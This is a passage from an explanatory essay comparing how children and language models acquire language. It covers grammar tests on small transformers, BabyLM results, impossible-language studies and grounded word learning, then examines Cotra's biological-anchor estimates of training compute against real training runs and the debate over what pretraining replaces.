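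Yang and colleagues ran a broader test on transformers. Their training text mixed speech to children with other conversation, subtitles and simple written English. The 10- and 50-million-word versions left out sentences that directly demonstrate the rules being tested, so the networks had only indirect evidence of those rules. The researchers gave each network pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability.

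They tested three kinds of rule besides the one for yes/no questions. The first restricts which part of a sentence a question can ask about. It rules out "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The second determines whom a word like "herself" refers to. The third governs when "want to" can be shortened to "wanna". It allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

| Rule | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words, nothing removed | GPT-2, an older model, with 40 gigabytes of text |
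|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a question can ask about | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Yes/no questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
| "Herself" and "himself" | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% |

After training on 10 million words, the networks scored significantly above the 50% expected from guessing on all four rules, though only by a few percentage points on yes/no questions and on "herself" and "himself". A general learner can therefore learn something about these rules from indirect evidence. Accuracy rose with more text for three of the rules. These results count against the third premise as a general claim about grammar.

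The networks did not learn yes/no questions, however, which are Chomsky's own example. They stayed near chance at every child-sized amount of text, whereas children master the rule before they are five. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored above 90% on every kind of sentence, but it had read much more text than any child encounters. GPT-2 scored poorly on "wanna", probably because the word hardly ever appears in written text.

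### Giving a network a bias

If ordinary networks lack a useful bias, researchers can try to add one. Yang and colleagues tested three biases in networks trained on 10 million words of text. They trained one network on strings of matching brackets before training it on English, to prepare it for phrases inside phrases. They pushed another to link words according to the grammatical structure of each sentence. They made the third attend mostly to nearby words at first, as a child with a limited memory might. The biases improved the networks' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with the disputed rules.

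Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths reported a more systematic method in 2025. They began with a Bayesian learner whose prior favours languages built from a few simple operations, such as repeating a pattern or nesting one inside another. Such a learner needs few examples, but it is too slow and rigid for real English. McCoy and Griffiths therefore drew many small artificial languages from the prior and trained a neural network on them. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting parameters so that it would learn the next one from fewer examples.

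The finished network had acquired the Bayesian learner's preferences but did not contain any particular language. It learned new artificial languages from far fewer examples than a network with random starting parameters did. Unlike the original Bayesian learner, it could also learn from millions of words of real speech to children, although its advantage over the random network was much smaller there.

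This is a useful model of what a genome might supply, because the inherited part is a preference for certain patterns and the child's surroundings supply the language. It doesn't settle whether the preference is specific to language, because repetition and nesting also occur in music and plans, and a brain might have acquired a bias towards them for reasons other than language.

### The BabyLM challenge

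In BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that models that used more computation did better in the 2024 round. Since 2025 the organisers have limited entries to about ten passes through the data, because no child hears everything hundreds of times.

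Many entrants try giving the model easy text first and harder text later. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report that changes to the training objective or the network's design worked better. The 2025 winners included:

- a diffusion model, which learns by restoring hidden words;
- a mixture of experts, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs;
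- a model that wrote stories and received scores from a larger model.

Progress was uneven. In the 100-million-word track, the entry that won on language tasks averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by the best version of the previous year's winner. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3, one point above the best version of the earlier model. Some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but they scored below both that model and people on broader tests of understanding.

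*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track in which models train on a total of 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) reported that their entry led the multilingual track when they submitted it, scoring 52.4 against 45.9 for the organisers' baseline. They joined short snippets into longer passages, then used an existing language model to remove hesitations and repetition and translate the result. Joining the snippets made the largest difference.

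That entry is poor evidence about learning from a child's input, because the model that rewrote the text had trained on far more than 100 million words. The winner of a separate contest for Chinese used a simpler addition. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model also learned to predict pinyin, the spelling of each word's pronunciation in Roman letters.

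The 2026 entries still score higher on grammar than on world knowledge. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, the model with the best average scored 78% on BLiMP, a grammar test, but only 55% on a test of world knowledge where guessing gives 50%. It scored 22% on tracking objects moved between boxes, where guessing gives 20%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest world-knowledge score in the 100-million-word track was 59.5%. A related model showed no reliable match between the order in which it learned words and the order in which children do.

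These models also don't learn well from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the induction heads behind this ability develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about 19 times the word limit, and repeating the data ten times doesn't reach it. A small model may therefore never develop this faster way of learning that a large model has.

### Impossible languages

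A learner could need less data because it never considers most of the wrong answers. Linguists have found patterns that seem to hold in every human language. For example, grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases, never on counting words from the start of a sentence. Linguists call a language that breaks such a pattern impossible, and Chomsky's supporters argue that language models would learn an impossible language as easily as English.

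In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues reported that a small version of GPT-2 learned English more efficiently than altered versions of English. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) describes a similar result. In that study, the model's final prediction error was 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 on text where negation followed an odd-or-even rule, and 1.81 on reversed text.

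Critics think such results come from the choice of impossible languages. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the models had the most difficulty with a language of randomly shuffled words. Any learner would find that difficult, because shuffling destroys patterns that help predict the next word. The models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

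The results for English also don't extend well to other languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that models don't separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), models learned each language about as easily as its altered versions, and often did better on the altered ones.

Ordinary language models probably lack some bias that limits human languages, and this could be one reason they need more data than children do. That bias need not be an inherited grammar. Languages might avoid counting rules because people can't count words while they talk, a memory limit that would affect any task. Evidence from people is also limited. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that experiments with invented languages are short and that participants already speak a real one.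 Raising a child on an impossible language would avoid both problems, but it would be unethical.

### Words from one child's video

All these models learn from text, but a child learning the word "ball" can usually see one. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on video from one child's head-mounted camera and transcripts of what people said around him. Training made the network's representation of each image more similar to that of the words spoken at the time, and less similar to that of other words. The network could then match many common nouns to pictures.

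*Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that the collection contains 194 hours, recorded for about two hours a week when the child was between 6 and 30 months old. If he was awake for 12 hours a day, that is about 2% of his waking hours in those two years.

The network learned which objects some nouns name without innate knowledge of language or an understanding of what a speaker meant, so neither is necessary for that. But verbs and grammar are much harder to learn from matching words to images. The footage also came from a child who chose where to turn his head, and the network benefited from those choices.

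Later work addressed other weaknesses. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used automatic transcription to extend the method to three children and seven times as much data. The original approach shuffled the video and repeated it hundreds of times. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead played one child's recordings through once, in order, while letting the network revisit stored samples, much like recalling memories. This approach outperformed other methods that learn from a continuous stream and substantially narrowed the gap to a network with unrestricted access to the data.

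### Why children might need less data

Children's efficiency with data is weak evidence for innate knowledge of language, because there are several other ways to learn more from each word. Frank's study suggests one of them. He used parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese to examine how the odds that a child says a given word grow with age.

In his model, those odds are proportional to age raised to the power *κ*. If every word a child hears counted equally throughout childhood, *κ* would be 1, and doubling the child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of *κ* run from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500 to 10,000. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

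Frank also trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and *κ* stayed close to 1 for these models. So children, unlike these models, become much better at learning words as they grow. Parents' reports partly measure how well a child can pronounce words, which may inflate the children's figures, but the difference is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

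Innate knowledge of grammar doesn't obviously predict this acceleration. Frank thinks it happens because children's memory and processing speed improve, and because they use the words they already know to work out new ones. The improvements in memory and processing speed could be inherited without being specific to language. Using known words to work out new ones is learning to learn, which neural networks can also acquire with the right training.

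**A better learning rule** in the brain could also explain much of the gap. BabyLM entrants get different results from the same text by changing the objective or the network, so current methods don't extract everything the text contains. But their gains so far are small compared with a data gap of thousands to one.

**Richer input** is another possible explanation, since children see and touch things and talk to people. BabyLM offers little support for it. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry with images beat the organisers' baselines, and that no entry that interacted with a teacher model beat those that learned from text alone. Blind children also learn language, so sight can't be essential. Still, captioned photographs and a chatbot's corrections are crude substitutes for a parent who names whatever the child is holding.

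**Active choice** lets a child look, point or ask when something is unclear, and so gather examples that resolve it. A model can't control the order in which it receives its text. **Innate rewards** could direct the child's choices, for instance by making voices and faces attractive. These rewards would be inherited information, but they would contain no grammar.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

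*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes one purpose of BabyLM as making models more like children, so that we can learn more about people from experiments on them. Researchers could separate these explanations by raising many artificial learners in the same simulated home, giving each the same number of words, and changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
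|---|---|---|
| Innate grammar | Add a bias specific to language | The learner masters yes/no questions without direct examples, but is no better at other kinds of pattern |
| Better learning rule | Change the learning rule and keep the data the same | The learner needs less data for language, vision and invented patterns alike |
| Richer input | Add sight, sound and a caregiver who responds | The gain disappears when these are out of step with the words |
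| Active choice | Let the learner decide where to look and what to ask | It beats a copy that receives the same kind of experience chosen at random |
| Innate rewards | Add an attraction to voices and faces | Free choice helps much more with the attraction than without it |

The researchers would also have to test combinations, because a reward for listening to people is useless in a home without people. They should measure errors and acceleration as well as final scores, because a learner that reached a four-year-old's vocabulary with *κ* near 1 would have learned differently from a child.

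Nobody has run this experiment. The recordings cover too little of a child's life, and a simulated caregiver that responds like a parent would probably need a large language model, which would bring in knowledge learned from trillions of words. The experiment would also show only which ingredients are enough for a machine. To find out which ones children use, researchers would have to test its predictions on children with different experience, such as those who are blind or hear unusually little speech.

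## Estimating training compute from biology

A developer must supply computation, among other things, in place of evolution and childhood. Computation is easier to quantify than innate knowledge or drives, and Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to estimate it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called a model that could do this "transformative" and estimated how much computation it would take to train one with the algorithms of 2020.

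Cotra counted computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used as a starting point for estimating how many FLOP an AI's training will need. Cotra used six anchors, which gave estimates from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Much of that range comes from disagreement about which part of a brain's history counts as its training.

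### Childhood as the training run

The lifetime anchor starts from the idea that a person's training begins at birth and ends in adulthood. Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She allows 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, for someone to reach their most productive age. The whole training run is then:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

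The number of seconds in a lifetime is fairly certain, but the brain's speed in FLOP per second is not, because synapses don't multiply decimal numbers. Cotra cites a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on a signal 0.1 to 2 times per second. Her estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is roughly one operation per second for each of 10¹⁵ synapses. If each signal is equivalent to a hundred operations, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP.

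Cotra thinks training would have taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020, so she multiplies that figure by about 1,000 to get a median of 10²⁷, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. Her main reason is that artificial networks learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, played for 400,000 years of game time, while professional human players train for a few years. She also considers that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, physics or the structure of language. If so, developers would need extra computation, either to find out how to build in the same knowledge or to train the model until it catches up.

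She then raises the median again, to 10²⁸ FLOP. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasons that if a few hundred times as much computation could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP and gives less credence to amounts up to 10²⁷.

### Evolution as the training run

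The evolution anchor starts the training run with the first animals that had neurons. Cotra dates them to about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She then needs to know how much computation all the animals alive at a typical moment were doing.

Most of them were tiny. Cotra puts the number of nematodes, a group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*, at about 10²¹ and assumes that each performs 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. All the people alive today perform about 7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the worms, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none at all. She therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

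10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is 10¹⁷ times the raw lifetime figure. Cotra thinks developers could do better than evolution, which used much larger populations than necessary and selected animals by a noisy standard, since a well-designed animal can still die in a flood. But she leaves the median at 10⁴¹, partly because the estimate omits computation in animals before neurons evolved.

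### Models the size of a brain

Neither calculation says anything about the size of the AI. Cotra's three neural network anchors start there instead. She assumes that a transformative model would do about ten times as much computation as a brain and have as many parameters as an ordinary network of that size. She then estimates how much data such a network would need:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

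*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person would in one second. *P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*^α is the number of training examples. In a worked example, Cotra uses 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for α, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. For a brain-sized model, she puts *F* at about 10¹⁶ and *P* at about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

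*H* is the horizon length, or how much subjective time must pass before it's possible to determine in training whether a small change made the model better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word but might take a year for a model that runs a company, so each training example for the second model would require millions of times more compute. Cotra calls *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and uses separate anchors for short, medium and long horizons.

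Her argument for long horizons ties the neural network anchors to the dispute over evolution. People learn new skills from much less experience than gradient descent needs, and she thinks natural selection refined this ability over many generations. Selection could favor one way of learning over another only through its effects over an animal's life. If training has to find an equally efficient way of learning, each training example might also have to last months or years. But she also lists several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward steps that usually lead to good results, as parents praise homework long before it brings any benefit, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

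### The genome's bytes as parameters

For the genome anchor, Cotra keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, one for each byte the genome can hold. The idea is that evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than the brains they can grow into, rather than through all possible brains.

With so few parameters, the formula calls for about 21 billion examples. Each one lasts about five subjective years, which stands for a generation:

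10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 2.1 × 10¹⁰ examples ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Cotra reports a median of 3 × 10³³, a tenth of this product, because she combined probability distributions instead of single values. This tenfold difference is small compared with the differences between the anchors, which are factors of trillions.

| Anchor | What counts as training | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
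| Lifetime | One childhood and early adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples lasting seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Generation-long examples, few parameters | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples lasting minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples lasting up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by ancestral animals | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
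| None of these is enough | – | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how likely each anchor is to be right. Other accounts give different numbers. For example, a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, swaps two of the weights, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.

### What a change of belief does to the total

Supporters of the universal learner view will find the lifetime anchor natural, while supporters of the evolved modularity view will expect a single childhood to leave out most of the compute. The table below shows how much this affects the estimate. The first and last rows use invented weights for people confident in one view. Each total comes from averaging the exponents, since an ordinary average would depend almost entirely on the largest anchor.

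| Belief | Weights | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experience supplies nearly everything | Half lifetime, half short horizon | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Cotra's own weights, leaving out "none of these" | As above | 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Training must repeat most of evolution's work | 60% evolution, 40% long horizon | 6 × 10³⁹ FLOP |

The confident believers' estimates differ by a factor of about 20 billion. If someone considers only the lifetime and evolution anchors, moving ten percentage points of belief from one to the other changes their combined estimate about twentyfold.

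These combined figures can mislead. Someone who splits their belief evenly between the lifetime and evolution anchors gets 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is also Cotra's median for a medium horizon, although neither anchor predicts a figure close to that. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, observes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out in Cotra's forecast. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would hardly change her dates. Taking a side in the dispute over innate structure therefore changes an estimate enormously, but the dispute has very little effect on a forecast that spreads probability across the anchors, as Cotra's does.

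The positions also match the anchors only loosely. The compute a search uses is different from the size of what it finds. Cotra estimates that evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP, but the resulting genome fits in 750 megabytes. Evolutionary psychologists make claims about the result of the search, and they could consistently think that engineers will get the same structure with little compute, by copying it from brains or training it on suitable data. Cotra thinks the lifetime anchor could turn out right if, for example, researchers build in intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and a readiness for language. A universal learner also depends on evolution, because natural selection had to find the learning machinery.

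### How many lifetimes a search would take

If evolution mainly produced a good learning procedure, developers might be able to find one with far less compute than evolution used. They could design a learner, train it for the equivalent of a childhood, see what went wrong and try again. Fifty such attempts would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the raw lifetime figure, or 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at Cotra's median of 10²⁸ per attempt. Even the larger total is 200 billion times less than the evolution anchor.

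In comments on Cotra's draft, David Roodman (2021) takes a related approach that combines elements of several anchors. He starts from the fact that an animal's brain has only one lifetime to train. As in Zador's account, the animal learns within its life, and a slower outer process adjusts the learner between lives. The question is how many lives that outer process needs.

The answer depends on how much the designers understand. Natural selection works through blind changes, and each death provides little information about what went wrong. Engineers can inspect a failed model, test ideas on small versions first and reuse what they have already trained. But fifty attempts would be enough only if the designers began close to a working design. Cotra points out that researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it much more data-efficient, so she doubts that they will hand-write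 a learning rule as data-efficient as a person's. She expects that they will have to find one through training, and her long-horizon estimate shows how much compute that might take.

According to *Bio Anchors*, an earlier essay by Alexander, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the right anchor for training compute lies somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent system learns as much as it can from its experience. He expects new methods to move AI training towards the childhood end. This view is reasonable, but it narrows the estimate very little because the two ends are 17 orders of magnitude apart.

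### The cost of a world to evolve in

The evolution anchor counts only the computation done by animals' nervous systems. The blogger and forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that neurons respond to their surroundings, so anyone rerunning evolution on a computer must simulate those surroundings too. Simulating seas, weather, plants and predators might take more compute than simulating all the brains.

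The compute needed to simulate the world depends heavily on the level of detail. Giving the simulated world as much compute as the brains, 10²⁵ FLOP per second, would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that compute would provide about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second for every 10-metre by 10-metre plot, roughly what a 2013 games console could do. This might be enough for a simple physical world. Shared among 10²¹ worms, however, the same compute would provide only 10,000 FLOP per second per worm. If each worm needed surroundings that took 10¹¹ FLOP per second to simulate, the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

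Cotra expects the environment to need much less compute than the model that learns in it. This is clearly true of a language model, whose environment is a stream of text, but less obvious for a simulated ecosystem of competing animals. She could also reply that the environment doesn't have to imitate nature so closely, and that a game with rich strategy that needs little compute might select for intelligence just as well.

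Sempere's objection matters most to people who treat the evolution anchor as an upper bound on training compute because they think repeating what nature did would surely work. It weakens their argument, because 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough to repeat everything nature did. It has little effect on Cotra's overall estimate, in which the anchor has a weight of 10%.

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, first tried to quantify this objection but made little progress. They then used energy to bound the anchor. Sunlight powered nearly all animal life, so the energy that reached the Earth limits how much computation animals can have done. Converting energy to computation at the rate of a human brain gave an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and using the rate for a whole human body gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both are a little below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

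These bounds are looser than they look because they depend on how much of the sunlight is counted. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at Cotra's estimate of its speed, it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, all the sunlight that has reached the Earth in 600 million years would allow about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt present their work as an unpolished draft, and it is more useful as a rough check on Cotra's estimate than as a ceiling.

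### Whether a genome is like a small network

One objection to the genome anchor is that a genome is not a compressed trained network. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome's bytes describe a learner, whereas a trained network's parameters store what the network has learned, so there would be no reason to expect as many parameters as bytes.

This objection only partly applies to the anchor. Cotra does not need the genome to contain an adult's knowledge, because each of her training examples lasts for years and the simulated creature can learn during that time. The parameters describe only what the outer search adjusts between lives. On this reading, the anchor fits a universal learner quite well.

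The count of 750 million is harder to defend. Cotra acknowledges that a more careful version would estimate what fraction of the genome concerns the brain. If only the 49 megabytes under detectable selection count, her formula gives an answer about nine times smaller. With Worden's limit of 1.25 megabytes for a brain's design, the answer is about 170 times smaller. But nobody knows how to build a network with so few parameters that would do a brain's worth of computation. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations every time the network runs, compared with up to about 100 in an ordinary network. Gradient descent might not work on such a design.

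Cotra is sceptical for this reason, and also offers a test. She estimates that a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain could learn to pick up new video games as quickly as a person, and that training it as an ordinary network would have cost about $200 million in 2020. If the number of parameters that mattered were only the number of bytes in the mouse genome, training would have cost $2 million to $3 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that, but no model at the time could learn new games that quickly.

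She prefers to use the genome to estimate how much of a network's training needs long horizons. A large model might learn most of what it needs from quick feedback and require years-long examples only for a small core. The genome's length would then be only a hint about the size of that core, because a network might need far more parameters to learn a core that the genome encodes in a few megabytes.

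### Whether brains and computers can be compared at all

Yudkowsky's broader objection applies to every anchor. He argues that brains and artificial networks use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much one will need from how much the other uses. The number of operations doesn't measure what they achieve, since a poor algorithm can waste any amount of computation and a better one may need a tiny fraction of what nature used. He also expected researchers to find new methods that no steady trend in efficiency would capture. Alexander compares this to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920.

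Cotra partly addresses this objection by adjusting each anchor for the quality of 2020 algorithms and then lowering the requirement as algorithms improve. But her estimate depends mostly on these adjustments, and biology provides little evidence of how large they should be. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on Alexander's blog, quotes a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who examined her comparisons between human technology and nature's, such as how much less efficient dialysis machines are than kidneys and how much more efficient solar panels are than leaves. He points out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with learning algorithms and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

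The lifetime anchor's median is 10,000 times the biological quantity it starts from, and only judgement supports that factor, which is a serious weakness. Epoch AI likewise criticises the model for having so many free variables that its range of possible requirements is very broad. Horizon length, which makes the neural network anchors differ by a factor of millions, is no better supported. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that it can't be used in practice to estimate training compute. Horizon length is hard to measure, and developers can save computation by teaching a model short tasks before long ones.

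Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with many such criticisms but still finds the method useful because he wants rough limits from it rather than a date. Cotra's anchors give reasons to doubt that human-level AI would need either very little computation or an unlimited amount, whereas before 2020 a sceptic could say that it might need any amount. The anchors still leave a range of 13 orders of magnitude.

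### Comparison with real training runs

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so many of the figures for real models are estimates by outsiders. Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The last column of the table shows how long the animals in Cotra's evolution anchor took to do the same amount of computation, at 10²⁵ FLOP per second.

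| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Multiple of the raw lifetime figure | Equivalent time in evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10²³ | 0.1 | 0.01 seconds |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 | 0.25 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 | 4 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50 seconds |

Epoch AI found that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If that rate has held since Grok 4, the largest training runs of late 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This extrapolated figure is above Cotra's first median for the lifetime anchor, 10²⁷, and below the 10²⁸ she settled on. The short-horizon median is more than 3,000 times higher than the extrapolated figure, and the evolution anchor is more than 10 trillion times higher.

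Raw FLOP counts understate developers' progress because the anchors assume 2020 algorithms. Cotra expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute needed for a given result every two or three years. Alexander cites later estimates from Epoch AI that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient every year. Over six years, that would make each FLOP about 700 times as effective. A run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then be equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or a fifth of the short-horizon median. The multiplier is uncertain because measured progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and nobody can measure it for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

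### What passing the lifetime figure means

By 2022, developers had trained a model with more computation than Cotra thinks a brain performs in its first 32 years. The model was not transformative in her sense. She pictured one that would raise the world economy's growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

This result doesn't refute the universal learner view, which doesn't claim that gradient descent on text is as good as the brain's own learning procedure. A worse procedure can fail with the same amount of computation. The estimate of the brain's computation could also be wrong. If a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁵, PaLM used only a fortieth of a lifetime's computation. The result does count against the much stronger claim that any general learner with as much computation as a brain will end up with a person's abilities.

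The successes of these models don't refute the evolved modularity view either. Llama 3.1 can write working computer code and explain a legal argument, and its training took only as much computation as ancestral animals performed in four seconds. So a computer can gain those abilities without repeating evolution's search. But the evolved modularity view is about how people acquire their abilities, not how a machine can imitate them, and Llama 3.1 learned from text written by people, who already had whatever evolution gave them.

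The total compute used in a training run can't by itself show whether a learner needs built-in task knowledge. A run that tested this would need the right kind of experience as well as the right amount of compute. If a learner with no task-specific structure acquired an adult's abilities from something like a childhood's experience, using about 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be strong evidence that such structure isn't needed. If many good designs failed under those conditions but succeeded once researchers added innate content, that would support the modular view.

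Cotra's report estimated that transformative AI was equally likely to arrive before or after about 2050. According to Alexander, she had moved that date to 2040 by 2022. One reason she gave was that models might not need to learn how to learn over long horizons after all, which made short-horizon training more plausible.

Her estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be a larger error than anything in the biology. Alexander describes John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's updated version of her model. The model's inputs implied that effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, would grow 3.6 times a year, but Epoch AI's data gave 10.7 times. Using those data moved the updated model's forecast from 2043 to 2030, with no change to the biological anchors.

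## What pretraining replaces, and what is still missing

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, a network that starts with random parameters learns to predict text. By the end, the model can explain a joke or correct someone's grammar. A person needs an evolved brain, a childhood and a culture that already has jokes and grammar to do these things. Researchers disagree about which of these pretraining replaces, and their answers affect what they think AI systems still lack.

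| Process | What it changes | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The genome, over many generations | Instructions for growing a brain, in at most 750 megabytes |
| Childhood | The synapses of one brain | Nothing directly, because nobody can copy synapses into another brain |
| Culture | Language, tools, customs and writing | Knowledge that each person has to learn again |
| Pretraining | The parameters of one network | All the parameters, copied exactly |

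Pretraining adjusts connections in small steps, as learning in childhood does, but it also gives every copy of a model the same start, much as a genome does for a species. At two bytes each, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times what the human genome can hold.

### Learning from experience or from people

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks text is the wrong place to start. In a September 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), he argued that animals learn by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, whereas a language model learns to predict what a person would say next, not what will happen. He also argued that text gives the model no goal in the world, so the model can't find out whether it wrote the right thing.

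Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Arctic hunters have to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat so it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could work out all the steps alone, so young hunters copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but considered such imitation a small addition to learning by trial and error.

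Sutton also claimed that animals have no basic learning process of imitation. Young songbirds are hard to reconcile with that claim, because they learn to copy an older bird's song. But the older bird supplies only the sound, and the young one has to discover which movements produce it. In pretraining, a language model is given the exact output it should have produced at every step, and he is right that animals rarely get that.

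About a week later, Patel replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation can prepare a system to learn from experience. Developers have used rewards to train models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he argues that they couldn't have done this from scratch. A network that writes random text will almost never produce a proof, so it will almost never earn a reward to learn from.

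The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran into this problem in an early project at OpenAI, where he tried to train a program to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Rewards were too rare for the program to learn anything. Developers now start with a language model when they train such programs.

The history of Go programs partly supports both sides. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and played better. But AlphaGo had already surpassed every human player, so Patel expects human data to be useful on the way to systems that don't need it. He thinks evolution first built an agent that learns from reward and can choose to imitate, while AI developers are starting with imitation and adding learning from reward later.

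### "Crappy evolution"

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel asked Karpathy why an AI shouldn't learn everything from scratch, as Sutton wants. Karpathy answered that animals don't. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which he attributes to evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate what people have put on the internet. Karpathy calls this pretraining "crappy evolution" because it also produces a starting point with a lot of built-in ability.

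Patel objected that evolution supplies a procedure for learning, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. His reason is that the genome has no room for the state of every synapse. He goes too far if he means that evolution supplies no knowledge at all, because burrowing mice and newly hatched chicks inherit some.

Karpathy largely agreed, and said that during pretraining the network picks up facts and, separately, develops general abilities such as in-context learning. He thinks the facts can get in the way. When he wrote an unusual piece of software, coding models kept trying to add a standard component that he had deliberately left out, because their training data contained so much code that used it. He would like to strip out most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core", which he guesses would need about a billion parameters.

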